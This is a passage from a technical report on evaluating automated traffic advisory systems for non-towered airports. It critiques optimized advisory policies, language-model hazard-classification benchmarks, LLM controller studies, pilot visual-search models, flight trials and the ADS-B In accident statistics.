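The ranking reversed, with the policy that sent the most messages (β = 0.01) reaching an NMAC sooner than a silent system. The policies with β at 0.5 and 1.0 sent on the order of one message a minute and went longer before an NMAC than the silent system. They mostly delayed NMACs rather than preventing them. About 900 of the 1,000 runs at β = 0.5 still ended in one, compared with about 1,000 for the silent system. Those totals are weak evidence about real airports because the simulated pilots never watched for each other.

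Mahboubi and Kochenderfer trace the reversal to the taxi area. Each aircraft waiting there adds a penalty of 10 per step. At β = 0.01, a message also adds a penalty of 10, so the system does better by sending aircraft onto the runway quickly. At β = 0.5, the penalty for a message is 500, while the total discounted penalty for an aircraft that waits forever is only 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200. The system then gains nothing by speaking just to end a wait, but it can still speak to prevent a collision.

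In the simple model, sending out more aircraft was fairly safe because they all moved at the same instant and the system could plan around that. In the 3D simulation, fast aircraft caught up with slow ones, and the plans failed. *Autonomous Air Traffic Control for Non-Towered Airports* (Mahboubi, 2015), an abstract of the dissertation research, attributes the failure to this timing difference alone. That is compatible with the explanation based on low message costs, since low costs put more aircraft in the air and the timing error made them harder to keep apart. The researchers left testing the effect of a different taxi cost to future work.

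The quieter policies produced more flight hours than silence did, so their advantage did not come from keeping aircraft on the ground. But the silent system was a weak baseline, because its simulated pilots chose their next leg at random and took no account of other traffic. Even without advice, real pilots who hear each other's calls would do better than these simulated pilots, so the system would have less room to improve on them.

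### Testing a policy outside its own model

Optimization fits a policy to its model, including the model's mistakes. Good results in that model show that the optimization worked, but they are weak evidence that the advice is safe. If the Stanford researchers had stopped after the simple simulation, they would have chosen the policy that later did worse than giving no advice.

The 3D simulation corrected the timing but still assumed that the system had every aircraft's exact position and that pilots followed 95% of its advice. A more serious weakness for use on a CTAF is that the simulated pilots made no radio calls, so the simulation could not show a system message blocking a pilot's call. The β term made the system send fewer messages, but the NMAC results did not include any harm from sending too many. One message a minute may therefore be a bad rate at Ballina even if it works well at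 a quiet airport.

The researchers also tested what happens if the estimate of cooperation is wrong. In the simple model, with β at 0.5, a policy designed for α = 0.95 did about as well as one designed for the true value, as long as the true value was above roughly 0.5. This is encouraging, but the result may hold up no better in 3D than the ranking did.

A developer should therefore test any learned or optimized policy in a simulator that does not share the policy's assumptions, preferably one that others have built from recorded traffic. The tests should include blocked calls, slow responses and aircraft that the sensors miss. The developer should also compare the policy with giving no advice and with a simple rule, such as warning when two aircraft will reach final within 30 seconds of each other. If the developer uses those tests to choose β, the final comparison should use different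 traffic.

Research on assistants in other fields offers little help in deciding when the system should speak. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found nine works in which the system learns when to intervene and six that use rules or thresholds. Rules are easier to inspect but work poorly when conditions change. Almost none of the works directly addressed what a learned policy should be allowed to do, to whom, and under how much uncertainty.

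### What the 2016 thesis changed

*Automated air traffic control for non-towered airports* (Mahboubi, 2016) replaced several of these assumptions. Its model learns from radar recordings how aircraft move around the pattern, so it no longer has to treat every possible next leg as equally likely.

The system also no longer has each aircraft's exact position. It estimates the position from imperfect observations with a particle filter, which keeps many possible positions and gives more weight to those that fit each new observation. If half the weight is on downwind and half on base, the system has to choose a message that makes sense in both cases, or wait.

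Finally, aircraft no longer change legs all at once. The simplest version gives the time spent on each leg an exponential distribution, which is easy to calculate with but unrealistic, because it implies that an aircraft that has been on downwind for a minute is no closer to turning than one that has just arrived. Mahboubi also tried phase-type distributions, which can avoid this by dividing a leg into several hidden stages. For example, if a leg lasts 60 seconds on average, the standard deviation is 60 seconds with one exponential stage and 20 seconds with nine equal ones. More stages make the timing more realistic but add states to the calculation.

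These changes directly address the timing error behind the 2015 reversal, but they do not show how pilots will respond to advice. Radar recordings of an airport without an advisory system contain no such responses, so a developer has to get α from trials with pilots.

### When frequent advice stops working

A single value of α may not be enough, because pilots might pay less attention to a system that speaks too often. *When not to help* (2025) simulates a person receiving AI advice over 100 steps, with familiar and unfamiliar situations alternating every 20 steps. Unnecessary advice in familiar situations made the simulated person less likely to follow advice in difficult ones. The simulated person made 77% of decisions correctly with no advice, 85% with constant advice and 91% when the system gave advice selectively. The size of the effect depends on the equations the researchers chose,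 so it cannot predict what pilots will do.

A system could do this by estimating separately whether a pilot needs help and whether the pilot will accept it, as *PRISM* (2026) does for users of software assistants. The less likely the user is to need help, the more likely they must be to accept it before the assistant speaks. *PRISM* also reasons for longer when the decision is close. There would be less time for that near a runway, where an aircraft at 180 knots covers about 1,500 feet in five seconds.

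At a trial airport, a developer could vary the limit on message rate from day to day and record how often pilots act on the advice. If pilots act on it less often on days with more messages, the policy needs a value of α that falls as the system sends more messages.

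## Testing language models on recorded and synthetic traffic

Before asking pilots to use an advisory system, a developer can run its software on recorded or synthetic traffic and compare the output with known answers. These offline tests put nobody at risk and are easy to repeat after every change. They can show how often the software recognizes danger and how often it raises a false alarm, at least for traffic like that in the test, but not whether a warning would reach a pilot in time or what the pilot would do about it.

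*Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* tested six language models on classifying situations at Half Moon Bay as "nominal" or "danger" from radio transcripts and weather reports. It proposes the method for reviewing flights afterward, not for live advice, but adds that pilots could see the model's one-sentence explanations.

### The Half Moon Bay benchmark

The researchers built 100 synthetic scenarios of 12 types, including two aircraft on final at once, silent traffic, runway incursions and normal operations. For each scenario, a program chose the aircraft, a weather report and a timed series of positions. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, turned these into radio calls, and other software read the calls aloud in a different voice for each aircraft. People with general aviation flying experience checked that the calls were plausible and that each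 scenario's label was unambiguous.

Six scenarios were examples in the prompts, which left 94 for testing, 63 dangerous and 31 nominal. Each model had six runs, one for each combination of prompt (no examples, three or six) and way of answering (directly or after step-by-step reasoning). The table gives each model's best run and the range over all six, calculated from the accuracy and other scores in the paper.

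| Model | Missed dangers, best run | False alarms, best run | Missed dangers, all runs | False alarms, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1 of 63 (1.6%) | 2 of 31 (6.5%) | 1 to 16 | 0 to 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 (3.2%) | 2 (6.5%) | 1 to 7 | 2 to 10 |
| GPT-4o | 6 (9.5%) | 0 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 (9.5%) | 0 | 6 to 11 | 0 to 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 (14.3%) | 0 | 9 to 60 | 0 |
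| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 10 (32.3%) | 0 to 1 | 10 to 21 |

The best runs look good, especially for Qwen, which is small enough to run on a local computer. But the prompt often mattered as much as the model. Qwen missed one danger in its best run, and it missed 16, a quarter of the total, when it was given six examples and answered directly.

Mistral was much worse. It missed nine dangers when it reasoned step by step without examples, 58 with three examples and 60 with six. The researchers looked at individual answers in a related test and found that Mistral's reasoning often identified the hazard correctly but its final answer was a generic "nominal" or "warning", so a developer who read only the reasoning would not have noticed the problem.

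### What 63 dangerous cases can show

GPT-5.4 missed no dangers in its best run, but its true missed-danger rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the 63 cases are independent, the chance of missing none is (1 − *p*)⁶³, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.6%. The result therefore rules out only rates above about 4.6%, or one missed danger in 22, with one-sided 95% confidence. For Qwen, which missed one danger, the limit is about 7.3%. The test is too small to show which model misses fewer dangers.

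The false-alarm rates are even less certain because there were only 31 nominal cases. A two-sided 95% interval for GPT-5.4 is roughly 17% to 51%. The three models with no false alarms in their best runs could have true rates as high as 9%.

These limits are probably too optimistic. The researchers picked each model's best run by its score on the same 94 cases, so some of that run's advantage over the other five is probably luck. The cases also come from one generator, with a dozen scenario types at one airport. A model that misjudges one kind of conflict may therefore fail on several similar cases, but the formula assumes that the cases are independent.

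### When danger is rare

Two-thirds of the test cases were dangerous. At a real airport, the share would be much lower, and that changes what an alarm means. If a share π of situations is dangerous, *m* is the missed-danger rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose one situation in 100 is dangerous. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 situations if each model's best error rates held.

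| | GPT-5.4 | Qwen 2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers flagged, out of 100 | 100 | 98 |
| False alarms in 9,900 safe situations | 3,194 | 639 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 3% | 13% |
| Share of alarms that were real in the test | 86% | 97% |

A system that assessed the traffic once a minute for eight hours would give about 150 false alarms with GPT-5.4 and 30 with Qwen. Pilots would soon stop listening to either. Models with these error rates could still be useful for reviewing flights afterward. A safety analyst using GPT-5.4 would have to check about a third of the 10,000 situations but would find all 100 dangers.

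The 1% is only an illustration. The researchers drew their hazard types partly from NASA's voluntary incident reports, which don't provide a real rate. Under the prompt's broad definition of danger, the share could be far above 1%, but many of the "real" alarms would then be about optional radio calls.

A developer can accept more missed dangers in exchange for fewer false alarms by requiring the model to be more confident before it raises an alarm. The scores suggest that this could help, because in each model's best run a randomly chosen dangerous case would score higher than a randomly chosen nominal one at least 95% of the time. But when danger is rare, a threshold high enough to keep false alarms acceptably few might make the model miss many more dangers, and 31 nominal cases are too few to find the right threshold.

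### Urgency, noise and missing calls

The researchers also split "danger" into "warning", which pilots can still resolve with ordinary advisory actions, and "hazard", where a collision or serious conflict is imminent. This is closer to the decision a live system has to make. GPT-4o and Claude did best, at 83% correct. On scenarios about runway incursion risk and go-around conflicts, accuracy ranged from near zero to 100% depending on the model.

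Response time also matters because an aircraft at 180 knots covers about 2,300 feet in the roughly 7.5 seconds Claude took per scenario. GPT-4o took about two seconds.

An appendix describes tests of poor audio and incomplete transcripts, using only the three models that anyone can download. In one test, the researchers added steady random noise at 5% to 75% of the signal. Qwen's results barely changed. Mistral's and Gemma's improved slightly with a little noise, then got worse and leveled off as noise increased. Using a much smaller speech recognition model also did little harm in most cases, which suggests that the main difficulty was judging the situation rather than transcribing the audio.

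That may be true only of clean synthetic speech. Steady noise does not reproduce two pilots transmitting at once, a call with its first word cut off, or a pilot on the wrong frequency. On real CTAF recordings, the Georgia Tech system described earlier got about a third of the words wrong even when it was given local information.

In another test, the researchers hid 10% to 80% of the words, or the same share of whole calls. Results generally worsened gradually as more words were hidden. Losing whole calls is more like what happens on a busy CTAF, but the paper is inconsistent about how much it matters. According to a figure caption, it was "substantially more destructive at every rate" than losing words, but according to the text, whether it was worse depended on the model.

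The scoring of this test may also penalize models for following their instructions correctly. Hiding calls lowered scores most for the "nominal" label. But the instructions define a missing position call as at least a warning, so a nominal scenario with its downwind call removed is arguably no longer nominal, yet it kept its original label. A fair test would relabel scenarios after removing calls. It should also sometimes remove a call without leaving a placeholder, since a live system may have no sign that a pilot tried to speak.

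### What the labels measure

The scenarios may be easier to classify than real traffic. GPT-4o was given the hazard type and the label when it wrote the calls. It was also instructed not to have pilots repeat a position "unless there is a conflict", so repetition alone could reveal the label. In a sample scenario with two aircraft on final, one pilot announces a "traffic conflict on final" and the other reports a "near midair". A keyword search could probably label this scenario correctly. The paper compares the language models only with each other, so it is unclear how much better they are than a keyword search.

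The sample also has timing errors. The scenario gives the arriving Cessna a speed of 85 knots, but its pilot reports two miles and, 36 seconds later, half a mile, which would require about 150 knots. A good advisory system should check calls against speeds, but one that did might do worse on this test because of such errors.

GPT-4o was also one of the six models tested, so it may have had an advantage in interpreting its own phrasing. Any advantage was probably small, because it did not have the best score on the two-label test.

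The prompt's rules are another source of error. They attribute straight-in calls at 10, 5 and 3 miles to the FAA's circular, but the FAA recommends a call between 8 and about 10 miles, then coordination with other traffic. A model that follows the prompt could mark a pilot down for skipping calls that the circular does not list.

The models received no aircraft tracks, so they could learn about an aircraft that had no radio only if another pilot mentioned it. Even a perfect score would not show whether they could detect such aircraft when no pilot mentioned them.

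### The real recording

The researchers tested the full method, which uses aircraft tracks and a chart as well as the calls and weather, on one real recording from Half Moon Bay. The recording is of the straight-in approach to Runway 30 described at the start of this report. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled it a hazard with 91% confidence and concluded that the aircraft in the pattern had violated the right-of-way of the one on final.

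The transcript probably combines two arriving aircraft under one call sign, N100AB. Under that call sign, one pilot seems to report a six-mile final and then, 33 seconds later, a position ten miles out. Later, a "4-mile final" comes six seconds before a report of seven miles.

| Time in recording | Faster aircraft | Slower aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 3:44 | 12 miles, 3,400 feet | |
| 4:10 | | 6-mile final, 1,500 feet |
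| 4:43 | 10 miles, 3,300 feet | |
| 5:49 | | 4-mile final |
| 5:55 | 7 miles, 2,600 feet | |
| 6:46 | 5 miles, 1,900 feet | |
| 7:49 | 3 miles | |
| 8:31 | 2-mile final, traffic turning in front | |

The faster aircraft averages about 130 knots over the nine miles from its first call to the three-mile call, and the slower one averages about 73 knots. The 8:31 call fits the faster aircraft better, because the slower one should have been within a mile of the runway by then. The speech recognition may have confused two call signs, or the researchers may have merged them when they replaced the real call signs with random ones. The ADS-B data printed with the transcript is inconclusive because the speed, 75 knots, fits the slower aircraft, while the altitude, 1,800 feet, fits the faster one.

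This changes what the pilot in the pattern may have done wrong. At 7:40, that pilot was on downwind and planned to turn base "after the traffic on short final", which may have been the slower aircraft. The pilot turned base 40 seconds later, ahead of the faster one. Gemini's explanation was that the pilot misjudged how quickly a single arrival was closing. The pilot is at least as likely to have been following the first arrival and lost track of the second. In that case, the useful advisory would have been "second aircraft, three-mile final."

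The right-of-way verdict is defensible but less certain than Gemini's answer implied. Section 91.113 in the eCFR gives priority to aircraft on final, but the answer cited the FAA's circular, which gives straight-in arrivals no particular priority, even on an instrument approach in good weather. The weather in this case was good, with a reported visibility of nine miles and a cloud base at 6,000 feet. An earlier ruling quoted in an NTSB order likewise accepted straight-in approaches if they did not interfere with aircraft flying a normal left-hand pattern. The regulation outranks the circular, but it is unclear where final begins, so a careful reviewer would have called this case disputed.

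It is also unclear how close the aircraft came. The researchers write that the violation led to a near mid-air collision, but according to Gemini's analysis, the arriving pilot's radio call prevented one. The paper gives no separation distance, so readers cannot check either account.

A developer could catch the call sign error with a simple program that calculates the speed implied by each pair of calls from the same aircraft. If an aircraft seems to fly backward or change speed by hundreds of knots, a person should listen to the recording before anyone uses it as a test case.

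### Language models as controllers

The Half Moon Bay researchers scored only the labels, so a model could get full marks for recognizing danger even if its explanation named the wrong aircraft. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, August 2026), by some of the same researchers, shows why the wording needs to be tested separately. In that study, nine models played the air traffic controllers for a Cessna on a real sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. The flight started and ended at Palo Alto, which has a control tower.

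The pilot's 36 calls were the same in every run, and the model produced each reply. The researchers varied the prompt, whether it included a transcript of another flight, and whether the conversation history contained the model's own earlier replies or the real controllers'. They ran each combination three times, which produced 19,440 turns.

Another model, GPT-5.5, graded 4,500 of the replies from 1 to 5. The average was about 4.1 for call signs and for brevity, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. The graded replies were the ones most similar to what the real controllers said, so the average for all replies may be lower. In one reply, a model told a pilot who was still in the air to taxi.

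A human expert regraded 180 replies more leniently than GPT-5.5, giving an average of 3.79 out of 5 for correctness where GPT-5.5 gave 2.89. Both gave correctness their lowest scores, but the expert could see GPT-5.5's grades, which probably made their grades more similar. Neither GPT-5.5 nor a single human expert is a reliable source of correct grades, and they disagreed completely on some replies. GPT-5.5 gave 1 to a reply that mentioned inbound traffic nobody had reported, while the expert gave it 5, including 5 for not inventing information.

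More detailed instructions did not help. The longest prompt, which specified a reply for nearly every stage of this flight, produced the replies least like the real controllers'. Ghazanfari and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. Once a model had answered with only "Roger", that reply stayed in its history and made another more likely. Replacing the history with the real controllers' words restored most of the lost similarity.

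In the researchers' main example, the model answers "Roger" when it should have ended radar service and sent the pilot to Hayward Tower. The longest prompt is partly responsible, though, because it requires exactly that answer when the pilot says "at or below 1400".

The real history contained wind and altimeter readings, and the models began adding invented readings to their own replies without being asked. A transcript of another flight made replies sound more like a controller's but had no clear effect on GPT-5.5's overall grades.

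The low correctness scores do not apply directly to a non-towered airport, because an advisory system does not issue clearances and these models, which had no traffic data, often could not have known the right instruction. A fluent message is probably still poor evidence of a correct one there. Inserting winds, distances and speeds directly from the sensors would be safer than having a language model write them. The system should also work out the traffic situation from current tracks for each message, rather than rely on its earlier messages.

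Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that current models should stay outside the control loop but could draft routine transmissions, support training or screen recordings. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but developers would still have to test them on CTAF messages.

### Specification for a better test set

A better test would mainly use continuous recordings from several non-towered airports, with synchronized audio, tracks and weather. The recordings should include quiet hours, because a set of interesting incidents cannot show how often a system raises false alarms. Synthetic cases would still be needed to test rare dangers, but the developer should report those results separately.

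| Part of the test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Definition of danger | A stated distance or time between aircraft, measured from tracks; missed radio calls get a separate label |
| Labels | At least two pilots label each case without seeing each other's answers or the model's, and may answer "unclear" |
| Undetected aircraft | Observers or cameras record aircraft that have no ADS-B Out or make no calls |
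| Synthetic cases | A model that is not being tested writes the calls; speeds and distances agree; pilots do not announce the answer |
| Paired cases | Two cases differ in one detail, such as a straight-in arrival at 90 or 180 knots |
| Poor radio | Real blocked, clipped and missing calls, with labels that still fit |
| Choice of prompt | The developer chooses it on some airports, then tests it once on others |
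| Timing | The system receives only what was available at each moment, and its processing time counts |
| Message | Graders check the aircraft, position, intention and any recommended action separately |
| Comparison | A keyword search and a simple rule based on tracks take the same test |

The timing requirement would change the results most. In the sample scenario with two aircraft on final, the model receives the whole minute of calls, including one pilot's announcement of a go-around. The reference advisory for that pilot is to go around. A useful system would have to detect the conflict about ten seconds into the transcript, when both pilots have announced final. At Watsonville, a warning after the turn to base would have counted as late.

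The test also has to be larger. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of dangers, a developer needs to test it on 299 independent dangerous cases if it misses none, or 473 if it misses one.

Hours are a better unit than cases for measuring false alarms. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that developers of collision avoidance equipment already track how often it alerts in harmless encounters, because needless alerts can tire pilots and make them distrust it. If false alarms occur independently, 30 hours of recordings without one would show that the rate is below about one per ten hours. Those hours are fairly easy to collect at a busy airport. Most of the 299 dangerous cases will have to be synthetic for some time because they are not easy to record, so the missed-danger rate will be only as believable as the scenarios.

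## Measuring the safety benefit

A system that does well on recorded traffic may still not make flying safer. Traffic advice works mainly by helping a pilot see the other aircraft sooner. Researchers have measured that effect in flight, but showing that it prevents collisions is much harder.

### How an alert helps a pilot find traffic

The FAA and the NTSB have both used a model of visual search developed at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Andrews (1989), in *Modeling of Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition*, treats seeing another aircraft as partly a matter of luck. In each second of looking, the pilot has some chance of spotting it, and that chance is proportional to how big it looks. The probability of having seen it by a given time is

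$$P=1-\exp\left(-\int\frac{\beta A}{r^2}\,dt\right).$$

Here *A* is the area of the aircraft as seen by the pilot and *r* is its distance, so *A*/*r*² is its apparent size. β measures how effectively the pilot searches. When the distance halves, the chance of a sighting each second quadruples, so most of the opportunity to see an aircraft on a collision course comes late. Haze also lowers the chance of a sighting.

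The value of β has to come from flight tests. The table combines Andrews's article with Andrews (1991), in *Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition Handbook*.

| Search | Pilots | β (per steradian per second) |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | 24 general aviation pilots | 17,000 |
| No alert | Airline pilots, in tests published in 1957 | 34,000 |
| Display showing the traffic's clock position | General aviation pilots, 109 encounters | 90,000 |
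| TCAS display, accurate to about 7 or 8 degrees | Six professional pilots, 66 encounters | 140,000 in the article, 130,000 in the handbook |

The usual claim that an alert makes search eight times as effective comes from dividing 140,000 by 17,000, which gives 8.2. The handbook gives a different value for what are apparently the same TCAS tests, and using it makes the ratio 7.6.

The difference between the two groups of pilots matters more than the difference between those two values. The pilots with TCAS were professionals who knew that a second aircraft would occasionally intercept them. The pilots without alerts were general aviation pilots who believed they were in a study of cockpit technique. Comparing general aviation pilots with each other gives a ratio of 5.3, and comparing professionals gives about four. Even the second comparison is imperfect, because the airline pilots knew that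 researchers were studying their eye movements and may have looked out more than usual. For an advisory system that gives private pilots a clock position, a ratio of five is a more reasonable assumption than eight.

In the flight tests, pilots saw the intruder in 57 of 66 encounters with TCAS (86%) and in 36 of 64 without an alert (56%), so the ratios above do not mean that pilots see five or eight times as many aircraft. The median sighting distance was 1.4 nautical miles with TCAS and 0.99 without. In five of the nine encounters where pilots with TCAS saw nothing, TCAS had issued a climb instruction, and the raised nose hid the aircraft passing below.

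### A head-on encounter

Two Piper Cherokees flying straight at each other in perfectly clear air, each at 130 knots, close at 439 feet per second. Seen from the front, a Cherokee has a visible area of only 35 square feet. In the handbook, Andrews assumes that the eye cannot pick out an aircraft until it spans about one sixtieth of a degree, which happens here 52 seconds before the collision. Andrews also assumes that a civil pilot must see the traffic at least 12 seconds before the collision for the sighting to be useful. A pilot who first sees it at that point has roughly an even chance of avoiding it.

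At a constant closing speed *v*, the distance is *v* times the time remaining, and the model becomes

$$P=1-\exp\left[-\frac{\beta A}{v^2}\left(\frac{1}{12}-\frac{1}{52}\right)\right].$$

Without an alert, βA/*v*² is 17,000 × 35/439², or about 3.1, and *P* is 18%. The handbook's table gives the same answer. With an alert, the calculation uses the lower β until the alert arrives and the higher one afterward.

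| Alert arrives | Chance of seeing the traffic in time, clock position (β = 90,000) | Chance with TCAS display (β = 140,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18% | 18% |
| 20 seconds before collision | 47% | 61% |
| 30 seconds before | 58% | 73% |
| 40 seconds before | 62% | 78% |

A ten-second delay reduces the safety benefit only slightly if the alert still arrives 30 seconds before the collision, because until then the other aircraft looks so small that even an alerted pilot will probably miss it. A further ten-second delay reduces the benefit more. A developer can use this calculation to decide how much processing time the software may take.

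It also helps with choosing between broadcasting an alert and sending it to one cockpit. If the two pilots search independently, the chance that at least one sees the other in time is 33% with no alert. It rises to 69% if one pilot is told the other aircraft's clock position 40 seconds before the collision, and to 86% if both are. Alerting both pilots, whether by radio or on separate displays, therefore adds a substantial benefit.

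These figures apply only when the system has detected the other aircraft. If it detects only three quarters of aircraft, roughly the share of the US fleet with ADS-B Out, one pilot's chance of seeing the traffic in time falls from 62% to about 51%. That chance would be lower still if the pilot looked less hard for aircraft the system misses.

A head-on approach is also close to the worst case for spotting another aircraft by eye. If the same two Cherokees approach at right angles, an unalerted pilot has a 59% chance of seeing the other aircraft in time, compared with 18% head-on, because the aircraft close more slowly and show more of their sides. Visibility of five nautical miles reduces the head-on chance to 8%.

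The model fits the traffic pattern less well than open sky because its simple form assumes that both aircraft fly straight and nearly level, while aircraft in the pattern keep turning. It also leaves out wings and window posts that can hide other aircraft. Andrews cautions that the model may need new pilot tests before use in the busy landing phase. The percentages are more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting how many collisions either would prevent.

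Pilots can miss traffic even when they have a good chance of seeing it. In 1986, an Aeromexico DC-9 and a small Piper collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Andrews calculated that the Piper's pilot had a 90% chance of seeing the DC-9 at least 12 seconds before the collision, but witnesses said neither aircraft took evasive action. The Piper's pilot may have been looking out of the other side for Disneyland, a local landmark. The DC-9's crew had a 42% chance of seeing the Piper in time, and a TCAS traffic alert would have raised that to 95%.

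### Trials of advice in flight

The FAA's Technical Center ran one of the largest flight trials of automatic traffic advice. *Pilot Utilization of Automatic Traffic and Resolution Advisories*, by Thedford, Novakoff and colleagues, describes the trial, in which 12 pilots flew six flights each and together met an intruding aircraft 424 times. A ground radar system sent each pilot a moving map of nearby traffic and, when a conflict developed, a suggested maneuver. The FAA dropped the system for TCAS in 1981.

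The researchers analyzed the 118 encounters in which the aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other and the system had suggested a maneuver. The average closest distance was 715 feet when pilots fully followed the suggestion and 582 feet when they did not. Fully following the advice was associated with 22.9% more separation.

That is encouraging, but the pilots chose whether to follow the advice, and they may have followed it more often in encounters that were easier to resolve. Counting only encounters that ended within 1,000 feet also distorts the result, probably by understating the system's benefit, because it leaves out any encounter in which a pilot followed the advice and got farther away.

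Pilots also saw the traffic sooner as they gained experience. In tail-chase encounters, where the intruder came from behind, the average time from the first advisory to a sighting fell from 144 seconds on the first flight to 88 on the last. Thedford and colleagues did not attribute the general improvement to the system, because they had too few encounters without it. The pilots may have become better at spotting the intruder or spent more time looking outside.

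The tail-chase encounters are stronger evidence that the alerts worked. On the last two flights, pilots saw the intruder in 18 of 45 such encounters. In 11 of those 18, they saw it while it was still behind them, where a pilot would rarely look without a reason. These encounters resemble the situation at Watsonville, where a faster aircraft caught up with a slower one on final.

In the trial, satisfaction and time to sight traffic took about four flights to level off, so pilots in future trials need practice before measurements start. Individual pilots maneuvered in 25% to 75% of their encounters, so for the same total number of encounters, a trial with many pilots is better than one with few. Pilots preferred basic traffic information to suggested maneuvers, which dropped to fifth place among the displayed items by the fourth flight. This supports starting with traffic positions.

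### NASA's tests of self-separation

NASA tested a more ambitious idea for non-towered airports without radar coverage. Controllers normally let only one aircraft at a time approach or leave such an airport in cloud. Under NASA's procedures, a computer at the airport gave each arriving aircraft a place in the landing order, and pilots used a traffic display to stay clear of each other.

*Feasibility of Self-Separation and Sequencing During GPS Instrument Approaches*, by Ramiscal, Murdoch and colleagues, describes an early flight test in which six pilots followed a simulated aircraft toward a virtual airport. The software told them to "Hold" or "Proceed". The researchers measured the share of time that pilots stayed at least three nautical miles or 825 vertical feet from the other aircraft, and concluded that the results supported the concept.

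Williams, Murdoch and Adams describe the later test in *The Small Aircraft Transportation System Higher Volume Operations (SATS HVO) Flight Experiment*. They chose twelve pilots from 15 who had already flown the procedures in a simulator. Each of the twelve had an instrument rating and fewer than 1,000 flight hours, and flew a Cirrus SR22 by hand in simulated cloud, using both the new procedures and the existing ones.

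| Measure | Existing procedures | New procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in airspeed | 5.82 knots | 4.82 knots |
| Typical error in course | 0.12 nautical miles | 0.08 nautical miles |
| Time within altitude limits | 97.4% | 98.4% |
| Workload on an approach with other traffic, from 1 (very easy) to 10 | 2.67 | 1.58 |

The altitude difference could easily be chance, but the other three differences were statistically significant. All twelve pilots preferred the new procedures. In the approach with traffic, however, the existing procedures kept them circling for more than 30 minutes while two other aircraft landed, and that wait probably explains some of the difference in workload and preference.

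This test provides little evidence about collisions because Williams and colleagues flew only normal scenarios. The display could detect conflicts and give alerts, but none occurred. The researchers also concluded that two procedures were equivalent when the differences between them were not statistically significant. On the approach without traffic, for example, pilots rated their awareness of traffic at 6.13 out of 7 with the new procedures and 5.25 with the old (*p* = 0.058). With only twelve pilots, the study could have missed a real difference. To show that a system does no harm, a developer should decide beforehand how large a harm would matter and then show that the data rule out a harm of that size.

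### The ADS-B In accident study

In their 2019 paper, *Measured Impact of ADS-B In Applications*, FAA contractors Daniel Howell and Jennifer King used accident records to compare private aircraft and air taxis with and without ADS-B In, which gives pilots traffic and weather information. AOPA's *Study shows accidents less likely with ADS-B In* reports 53% fewer accidents and 89% fewer fatal accidents among equipped aircraft.

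Howell and King identified aircraft equipped with ADS-B In from a marker in their ADS-B Out broadcasts and matched them with NTSB accident records for fiscal years 2013 to 2017. They estimated how much equipped and unequipped aircraft flew, once from the size of the fleet and once from hourly counts of aircraft in flight. The table gives the fleet-based rates per million operations from Aviation Safety.

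| Type of accident | With ADS-B In | Without | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 3.69 | 6.64 | 44% |
| Flying into terrain under control | 0 | 0.56 | 100% |
| Terrain and weather combined | 0.12 | 0.58 | 81% |
| Midair collision | 0 | 0.30 | Not statistically significant |
| All four types | 3.80 | 8.08 | 53% |
| All four types, fatal only | 0.22 | 1.98 | 89% |

The 53% reduction therefore applies to only four types of accident. Howell and King estimated that equipped aircraft avoided 38 accidents, 26 of them related to weather. With the hourly counts, the reductions were 48% for all four types and 88% for fatal accidents.

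The rates and the number of accidents avoided imply that equipped aircraft made about nine million takeoffs and landings. At the unequipped rate, they would have had about 2.7 midair collisions, but they had none. If ADS-B In made no difference, the chance of having none would still be about 7%. The study is consistent with a large reduction in midair collisions, but it cannot rule out luck. The 89% also rests on small numbers. Equipped aircraft had about two fatal accidents, compared with about 18 expected at the unequipped rate.

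A more serious problem is that owners chose whether to install ADS-B In. Those who installed it years before the 2020 deadline for ADS-B Out probably had more money for maintenance, newer aircraft and perhaps more training. A commenter on a pilots' forum made much the same objection in *Reported impressive reduction in accidents due to ADS-B In*, and pointed out that many supposedly unequipped aircraft had portable receivers. If ADS-B In works, counting those aircraft as unequipped would understate its benefit.

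Traffic and weather information don't show a pilot where the mountains are, so the fall in terrain accidents to zero suggests that something else differed between the two groups. One likely cause is the cockpit display itself. *Better With ADS-B The Proof is In* attributes the lower accident rates partly to the displays that owners typically add along with ADS-B, and Viola credits terrain displays with reducing fatal terrain accidents. Howell and King repeated the analysis with only weather accidents and midair collisions and still found 41% to 47% fewer accidents. This narrower analysis still doesn't remove the differences between owners.

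In Alaska, according to AEA (2020), they found that air taxis with ADS-B In had 55% fewer accidents of all kinds from 2005 to 2017 but no statistically significant reduction in fatal ones. The lack of a clear reduction in fatal accidents is odd if the equipment itself cut them by nearly 90% elsewhere, although the aircraft, the type of flying and the accidents counted were different.

Howell told AOPA that the analysis does not prove ADS-B In could have prevented the accidents involving unequipped aircraft. A fairer comparison would follow the same aircraft before and after installation, or compare aircraft of similar age, equipment and use. Such a study would also be more likely to detect an effect on midair collisions today, because far more equipped aircraft are flying.

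### Which outcomes to measure

The easiest outcomes to measure are the furthest from safety. In the table, they run from pilots' opinions to collisions.

| Outcome | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot preference | Whether pilots are likely to use the system | Pilots may like a system that does not make them safer |
| Workload | Whether the messages leave enough attention for flying | Low workload may mean that a pilot has stopped checking |
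| Time to sight traffic | Whether messages help pilots find other aircraft | Pilots in a test expect traffic, and seeing it does not guarantee avoiding it |
| Closest approach and spacing | Whether aircraft stay farther apart | Extra distance between aircraft already far apart adds little safety |
| NMACs | Whether dangerous encounters become rarer | They are rare, and some involve pilots who can see each other |
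| Collisions | Whether the system prevents the accident itself | They are too rare for almost any trial |

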